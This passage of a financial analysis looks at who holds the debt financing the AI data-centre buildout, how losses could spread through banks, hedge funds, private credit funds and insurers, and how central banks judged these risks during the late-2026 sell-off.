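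Williams's argument also covers only part of the debt, because hyperscalers issue at most about half of it themselves. CoreWeave is losing money and has heavy interest payments, so it looks much more like the carriers of 2000 than like Alphabet. Hyperion has far more leverage than Meta, but Meta's guarantee gives Hyperion's lenders protection that Winstar's lenders never had.

Bondholders would lose as much, relative to GDP, as they did in 2001 and 2002 only in a very bad bust. They lost $120 billion then, about 1.1% of GDP, which would be roughly $350 billion today. If investors again recovered 25 cents on the dollar, borrowers would have to default on about $470 billion, or more than 40% of the $1.1 trillion of public advanced-computing debt. For that to happen, either a hyperscaler would have to default or most of the other borrowers would have to fail. But this debt is growing quickly,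 and the $1.1 trillion excludes private loans.

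## Who holds the debt and how losses could spread

In 2002 most of the losses on telecom debt fell on investors who had not borrowed to invest, and the banks survived. The damage from widespread defaults on AI debt would also depend on who owns the debt and how much those owners have borrowed.

### The holders

Pension funds, insurers and bond funds around the world own the hyperscalers' bonds, and anyone who saves through a broad bond fund probably owns a few. Banks make many of the large construction loans and then sell parts of them to other lenders. The Federal Reserve lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles as holders of the riskier slices of the debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*). A slice is riskier when its holders get paid after other lenders or depend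 on a weaker borrower.

| Holder | Typical AI-related holdings | What could force it to sell or stop lending |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Construction loans, credit lines to companies and funds | Losses that use up capital |
| Life insurers | Long-term bonds, private loans, some riskier slices | Downgrades that raise capital requirements |
| High-yield bond funds | Bonds of lower-rated developers and neoclouds | Investors who can withdraw on any day |
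| Business development companies | Private loans to mid-sized companies | Withdrawals, and limits set by their banks |
| Hedge funds | Technology shares, bonds and derivatives | Lenders who ask for more security |

These holders also lend to each other. A life insurer that pays retirees' annuities may own debt issued by a private credit fund. The fund lends to a data-centre developer, and a bank lends to the fund. If the developer stops paying, the fund's investors lose first, and the insurer and the bank lose only if the losses are large. But the insurer may not know how much of its money depends on that developer, especially if it owns debt from several funds that lent to the same company.

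### The banks' $1 trillion

According to the Fed, the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit vehicles, and utilities involved in the financing.

A bank's exposure normally includes money it has promised to lend as well as money it has already lent. If a technology company has an undrawn $5 billion credit line, the bank has not yet lent anything it could lose, but the company can draw the money whenever it wants. Companies tend to do this when other lenders turn them away, which is a bad time for the bank to be lending.

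The total is broad in other ways too. A utility that supplies a data centre also supplies homes and hospitals, which would keep paying their bills after an AI slump. A private credit fund may have lent mostly to software firms or chains of dental practices. But hedge funds are not among the five categories, so the money that banks lend them against AI shares seems to come on top of the $1 trillion.

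Insured US banks had roughly $13 trillion of loans and $2.5 trillion of equity at the end of 2025. The exposure equals about 8% of those loans and 40% of that equity, but banks would lose 40% of their equity only if they lost the entire exposure. If borrowers behind a tenth of it defaulted and banks lost 40 cents on each of those dollars, the loss would be $40 billion, which US banks earn in about seven weeks. If borrowers behind a third of it defaulted and banks lost half of that money, the loss would be about $167 billion, or nearly seven months of profit.

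The borrowers that these examples treat as separate are often linked. A bank might lend $300 million to a developer, $200 million to a fund that holds a riskier loan to the same developer, and $100 million to the tenant. The Fed would classify these as exposures to three kinds of borrower, though all of them depend on the tenant's rent.

Banks also had capital close to a record high, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* measures capital mainly by dividing common equity, which absorbs losses first, by assets weighted for risk. A loan to a company has a higher weight than a government bond, so a bank needs more equity to back the loan.

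Banks hold large amounts of fixed-rate bonds and loans that have lost value because interest rates have risen, a weakness that 樊 mentions and that predates the AI boom. An AI slump might reduce these losses, since frightened investors usually buy government bonds, which pushes long-term rates down and the value of old bonds up. But if investors were also worried about government debt, long-term rates could rise, and banks would lose money from both the slump and the higher rates.

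### The first days: hedge funds and forced sales

If several large AI developers announced in 2027 that they needed much less computing than they had ordered, share prices would react within minutes. Loans would take months to go bad, and lenders could not call on some of the guarantees until the 2030s.

A fall in technology shares would hit hedge funds first. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money and $400 million of loans, all invested in technology shares. If the shares fell by 6%, the fund would lose $30 million. It would then have $470 million of shares but only $70 million of investors' money, so its leverage would rise from five to one to almost seven to one. To get back to five to one, it would have to sell $120 million of shares, about a quarter of its holdings. If many funds did this at once, prices would fall further and they would have to sell again.

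Fed governor Barr worries more about this than about defaults, according to EconoTimes. He said high borrowing could force hedge funds to sell quickly after a sharp reversal, and that banks should keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. Hedge-fund leverage was at its highest since 2013, and 樊 adds that a small number of funds account for much of it. That concentration makes the leverage easier to monitor, but it also means the failure of one fund would matter more.

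Banks have lost money this way before. Archegos, the investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, used borrowed money to build very large positions in a few shares. When those shares fell in March 2021, it couldn't provide the extra collateral its banks wanted, and they had to sell the shares as prices fell. The banks lost more than $10 billion between them, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. None of them had known how much Archegos had borrowed from the others.

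Forced selling can also spread to markets unrelated to AI. A fund that needs cash quickly often sells whatever is easiest to sell, which may be government bonds. The Bank of England found that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields during 2026, although worries about French politics and public finances also pushed yields up. The effect on British bonds and other markets was limited. So the mechanism works in practice, although losses on AI shares did not trigger it in this case.

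### Weeks later: withdrawals and bank credit lines

Most high-yield bond funds let investors withdraw their money on any working day, even though the bonds can take much longer to sell at a decent price. If a $1 billion fund holds $50 million in cash and investors want $150 million, the manager has to sell bonds. Managers often first sell the bonds that fetch a good price. This leaves the remaining investors with a larger share of hard-to-sell bonds, which gives them a reason to withdraw too.

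Business development companies have more protection against withdrawals. Shareholders in those listed on a stock exchange can't withdraw money and have to find a buyer for their shares. Unlisted ones usually buy back at most 5% of their shares each quarter. If investors ask to withdraw 20%, each gets about 25% of what they asked for and has to wait for the rest.

This is already happening. According to 樊's account of the Fed's findings, prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in. In February 2026 Blue Owl, whose other funds own most of Meta's Hyperion campus, ended regular withdrawals at one of its lending funds for individuals. It also raised cash by selling $1.4 billion of loans from three funds at close to full price.

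These funds have lent heavily to software companies, and many investors feared that AI would take those companies' customers. Data centres were probably not the main reason investors wanted to withdraw their money. If AI succeeds, a fund can lose money on its software loans and then have less to lend to data centres, which need AI to succeed. Holding both kinds of loan reduces the risk that all of a fund's loans go bad together, but investors who only want to leave will still want their money back, whichever loans are sound.

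Limits on withdrawals prevent fire sales, but a fund that has to save cash for departing investors still makes fewer new loans. Listed funds can also struggle to raise money for new loans when their shares trade below net asset value, because US law generally stops them from selling new shares below that value unless shareholders agree.

Banks could make this squeeze worse even if they lost no money themselves. A bank that lends to a private credit fund typically caps the loan at a percentage of the value of the fund's assets. If the cap is 65%, a fund that owns $1 billion of loans can borrow $650 million. If it borrows the full amount and a slump then cuts the value of its loans to $800 million, the limit drops to $520 million and the fund has to find $130 million in a bad market to repay the bank. Even without the repayment, the bank would still be protected, because the fund's loans would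 have to lose another $150 million, almost a fifth of their value, before they were worth less than the bank is owed.

In *Bank Lending to Private Credit* (2025), Berrospide and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that large banks had promised about $95 billion in credit lines to private credit funds and business development companies by the end of 2024, up from about $8 billion in 2013. They concluded that banks could pay out the unused part of those lines without much strain on their capital. Their figures predate most of the AI lending and cover only what banks lend to these firms. Vigna (2026) points out in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that the Fed knows much less about what the funds do with the money, and banks are lending more and more to them.

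### Months later: loans that nobody will replace

A developer whose construction loan falls due needs a new lender. If investors are withdrawing money from bond funds and private credit funds are holding on to cash, the developer may not find a loan it can afford, even with a finished building and a tenant who pays on time. The bank must then either extend the loan or take over the data centre, and it usually extends the loan.

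An extended loan ties up the bank's capital even though it isn't a loss. Suppose a bank arranged a $1 billion loan, planned to keep $100 million of it and sell the rest, and needs $10 of equity for every $100 of such loans. It expected to use $10 million of equity, but if nobody buys, it uses $100 million and can make $900 million less in other loans. If banks held a few dozen loans like this, they would start turning away borrowers unconnected to AI, and an investment bust would begin to resemble a credit crunch.

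The first step happened on a small scale in the autumn of 2026, when banks were left holding part of ZanKore's $3.1 billion loan. There is no sign that they stopped lending to others. CoreWeave is a larger test, because it has to repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027 and has ruled out issuing unsecured bonds at current prices. It expects customers' prepayments to help cover the shortfall.

### Years later: insurers and guarantees

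Life insurers are in some ways the best owners for this debt. They collect premiums for decades before paying most of the money out, and customers who cancel an annuity early usually pay a penalty. An insurer that owns a twenty-year data-centre bond can therefore wait out a slump, as long as the borrower survives it.

Insurers have little room for large losses. The Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers was still high by historical standards, according to 樊. For example, an insurer might have $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, with 5% of the assets in riskier data-centre debt. If it lost 30% of the money in that debt, it would lose $1.5 billion, which is only 1.5% of its assets but almost a fifth of its capital. It would then probably buy fewer corporate bonds of every kind until it had rebuilt its capital.

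A one-notch downgrade from the lowest investment-grade rating, where S&P has Oracle, would give US insurers little reason to sell a company's bonds. The basic capital charge under US insurance rules would rise from about 2.2% to about 3.2%, so an insurer with $1 billion of such bonds would need about $10 million more capital. The charge rises much faster at lower ratings, and an insurer might sell early if it expected several more downgrades.

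Losses would spread even more slowly through guarantees. Meta can first leave Hyperion in 2033, and Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by late October 2026. A guarantee protects lenders by moving the loss to a company like Meta or Nvidia. That company would probably cut investment to cover the loss, and its suppliers would then lose orders.

Shareholdings would spread losses in the same direction. Barr estimated that large cloud companies and chipmakers had more than $100 billion invested in AI developers and cloud start-ups. These investments are a small part of the investors' balance sheets but essential funding for the smaller companies. A large cloud company could write off its whole stake in a start-up with little harm to its own finances, but the start-up would have to find new funding.

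### Which links have already appeared

Some of these routes were visible by early December 2026. Others rest on reasoning or on what happened in other markets.

| Route | Observed by early December 2026 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | Cutting of borrowing amplified market moves | AI losses that force large sales of government bonds |
| Fund withdrawals | Net outflows and limits at business development companies | A run caused by data-centre defaults |
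| Bank lines to non-banks | Rapid growth in lending | Banks cutting many funds' credit at once |
| Refinancing | Banks left with part of ZanKore's loan | Widespread failure to replace construction loans |
| Life insurers | High leverage and holdings of riskier slices | Losses large enough to stop them lending |
| Guarantees | Large promises, with no payments by Nvidia | Many claims arriving together |

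Most of the links observed so far are ones that spread losses quickly. Slower links, such as guarantee payments, may be just as dangerous, but nobody could have observed a wave of those payments in 2026, when tenants were still paying rent and most of the buildings were unfinished.

### The sell-off of November and December 2026

The fall in AI shares that autumn was a partial test of how losses could spread. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Chip shares did much worse, with the main US chip index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St.

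Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a London conference on 10 November that the recent sell-off in AI shares looked orderly and so was not a pressing problem. Sina's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026) also reports her view that a repricing of AI companies' shares and debt wasn't necessarily worrying.

Shares may have had their worst week after she spoke. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before the Bank of England published its report, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices had partly recovered by 26 November but fell again in early December. On 4 December Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put the index at 24,187, almost the same as a month earlier. If people spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose in shares,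 as Bivens's rule holds, a lasting loss of $4 trillion would reduce yearly spending by about $80 billion, or roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP.

The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had made price moves in the sell-off larger by reducing their borrowing, but it didn't find that they had started the sell-off or sold the most. Ordinary investors also push prices down when they sell shares, but they can choose when to sell, while a fund that has to repay its lenders often can't.

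The Bank's main finding was that spillovers to other markets were limited. AI companies' continued ability to raise money supports this. Meta, CoreWeave and other AI-related borrowers kept finding lenders in November, and Anthropic sold its new shares, although they soon fell below the offer price. If investors had been panicking, they would have turned at least some of these companies away.

The test was still fairly gentle. Share prices fell because investors became less sure about future profits, but customers kept paying for AI and tenants kept paying rent. The sell-off therefore tested whether leveraged investors could cope with a fall of about an eighth in technology shares and a quarter in chip shares, but not what developers' lenders would do if a large tenant stopped paying. The Bank's report also came out before the fall on 4 December.

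The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors who lose money on shares could also cut their borrowing in other markets, "including sovereign debt markets" (quoted by Morningstar). Governments would then pay more to borrow just when they might want to spend to support the economy.

### How worried the central banks are

Officials reached different judgements over the year, partly because the borrowing grew so fast. In January 2026, before that year's surge in borrowing, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements called the risks to financial stability moderate. By June, others at the bank were warning about a possible shortage of demand and about borrowers who might pledge the same asset twice.

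Tobias Adrian, a longtime senior official at the International Monetary Fund, argued in a speech that month that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble (Adrian 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). He noted that profits had kept beating expectations and that investors were still distinguishing between companies, paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling software companies that AI might harm. By his measure, US share valuations had fallen from about the 95th percentile of their history to nearer the 80th, which is still high.

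There is good evidence that investors can tell companies apart, but it has limits. Telecom investors in 2000 could too, and many still bought bonds in WorldCom, which had an investment-grade rating. Software companies' share prices are also little help in judging whether anyone has built too many data centres.

Adrian was more concerned about how hyperscalers pay for their equipment. He said they were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets, with debt that could outlast the chips. The Bank of England's estimate of $305 billion of AI-related bonds is less than 40% of the $800 billion or more that the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026, so his figure presumably also includes private deals. He called the mismatch manageable while customers keep paying, but said free open models and competition between the leading developers threatened that income.

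Fed officials mostly stressed the banks' strength. On 1 October Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's Board, said private credit did not seem to be adding to the risks in the financial system at the moment, but that more information about it was needed (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). It is hard to be confident in her first point without that information, because if regulators can't see who owes what, a lack of visible trouble is only weak evidence that things are fine.

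Barr addressed this more directly in his speech on 16 November. He was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. Hyperscalers' total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecom companies in the earlier boom. His warning about opacity was about how a sell-off might spread once it had begun.

The figures support his view on direct losses. The $1.1 trillion of public advanced-computing debt is equivalent to about 11% of all US corporate bonds at the end of 2025, and very profitable companies owe much of it. But the debt is growing so quickly that his argument will not hold indefinitely.

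The European Central Bank has looked mainly at the hyperscalers' borrowing in euros and has seen little harm from it so far, though Lagarde expects the borrowing to grow. Most of the data centres and their banks are in the United States, so the ECB sees Europeans chiefly as lenders, who could lose money but have no say in what gets built.

The Bank of England was the most worried. On 26 November its Financial Policy Committee described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. It was also concerned about high energy prices, rising government debt and households with less money to spare, and thought several of these problems could hit at once.

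The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This total is made up of debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Fed counted $3 trillion of commitments and $800 billion of debt, which add up to about $3.8 trillion. The two totals don't confirm each other, because they cover different companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Bank of England's six as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Fed leaves out SpaceX and includes Broadcom and Nvidia, whose supply contracts and guarantees are very large.

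The Fed and the Bank of England differ in tone mostly because they were answering different questions. The gap between the two totals explains little of the difference, and neither total is a forecast of losses. Barr asked how much banks could lose on AI debt, and the answer was reassuring. The Bank of England looked at how far trouble could spread once it began, which depends on hedge funds, government bonds and foreign investors as well as banks. London is one of the world's main trading centres, and the British government bond market nearly collapsed in 2022, when pension funds that had borrowed money had to sell bonds quickly. The Bank therefore has good reason to worry about forced selling even when the first loss is small.

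The Bank expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027 and to raise it from more sources, including private lenders, with weaker companies borrowing too. It calculated that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators together were already borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK's. Barr's calmer view fits the end of 2026 better, when the debt was still fairly small and the sell-off had stayed mostly in shares. It would fit less well after another year of similar growth, particularly if companies like CoreWeave took on the new debt.

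Breeden's calm about shares conflicts with her own institution's warning less than it seems to. A fall in overpriced shares makes a later, larger crash less likely if the owners can afford the loss, but the Bank's report was about owners who can't.

### What authorities have done

The Fed's main check on the banks is its yearly stress test, which covers the large bank groups' AI exposures, as EconoTimes notes. Staff devise a hypothetical severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose. In the 2025 scenario, share prices would halve, house prices would fall by a third and unemployment would rise to 10%. The 22 banks tested would lose more than $550 billion in total, and their average capital ratio would fall from 13.4% to 11.6%, still far above the minimum. The larger of the two example bank losses above, $167 billion, is less than a third of the total loss in the stress test.

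This is one of the strongest reasons to think that banks could survive an AI bust. But a general recession scenario may not be severe for data centres, whose value could fall far more than that of offices or homes. In 2025 the Fed also ran two exploratory exercises, one in which five large hedge funds failed and one in which banks took heavy losses on loans to non-banks. It found that the large banks were well placed to cope with both. Neither exercise showed what the hedge funds' other lenders or the private credit funds would do next.

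In November 2026 the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced AI scenarios that cover a boom, a disappointment and attacks on critical infrastructure. The scenarios don't require banks to hold more capital. They could still be useful if staff work out which funds and insurers would be selling in a disappointment, since the stress test is weakest there.

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a study in which banks, insurers and private-market funds describe how they would react to a severe global downturn. The Bank's staff can then check whether these plans are compatible. For example, ten funds might all plan to raise cash by selling loans to the same insurers, while those insurers plan to stop buying. The Bank aimed to publish the final results in early 2027.

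Some authorities have been loosening the rules for banks. In December 2025, the Bank of England proposed cutting its benchmark for banks' core capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13% from 2027, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. For a bank with £100 billion of such assets, the benchmark would fall by £1 billion. The Bank argued that the cut would make it easier to lend to households and businesses, and that banks would still have £60 billion more than their minimum requirements. US regulators eased a separate limit on leverage for the largest banks from April 2026, though the effect on the capital of whole bank groups was less than 2%.

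The changes are small compared with the cushions banks already have, and the case for them had little to do with AI. But they slightly weaken Barr's argument, because he relied on strong bank capital to stop losses from spreading.

US senators wrote to the Treasury about the matter in January 2026. The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place a financial company other than a bank under Fed supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. The council did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014, and the last was released in 2018. It could in principle do the same to a large insurer or a private credit firm, but not to Oracle, Meta or Nvidia, whatever they have guaranteed, because the law covers only companies whose business is mainly financial.
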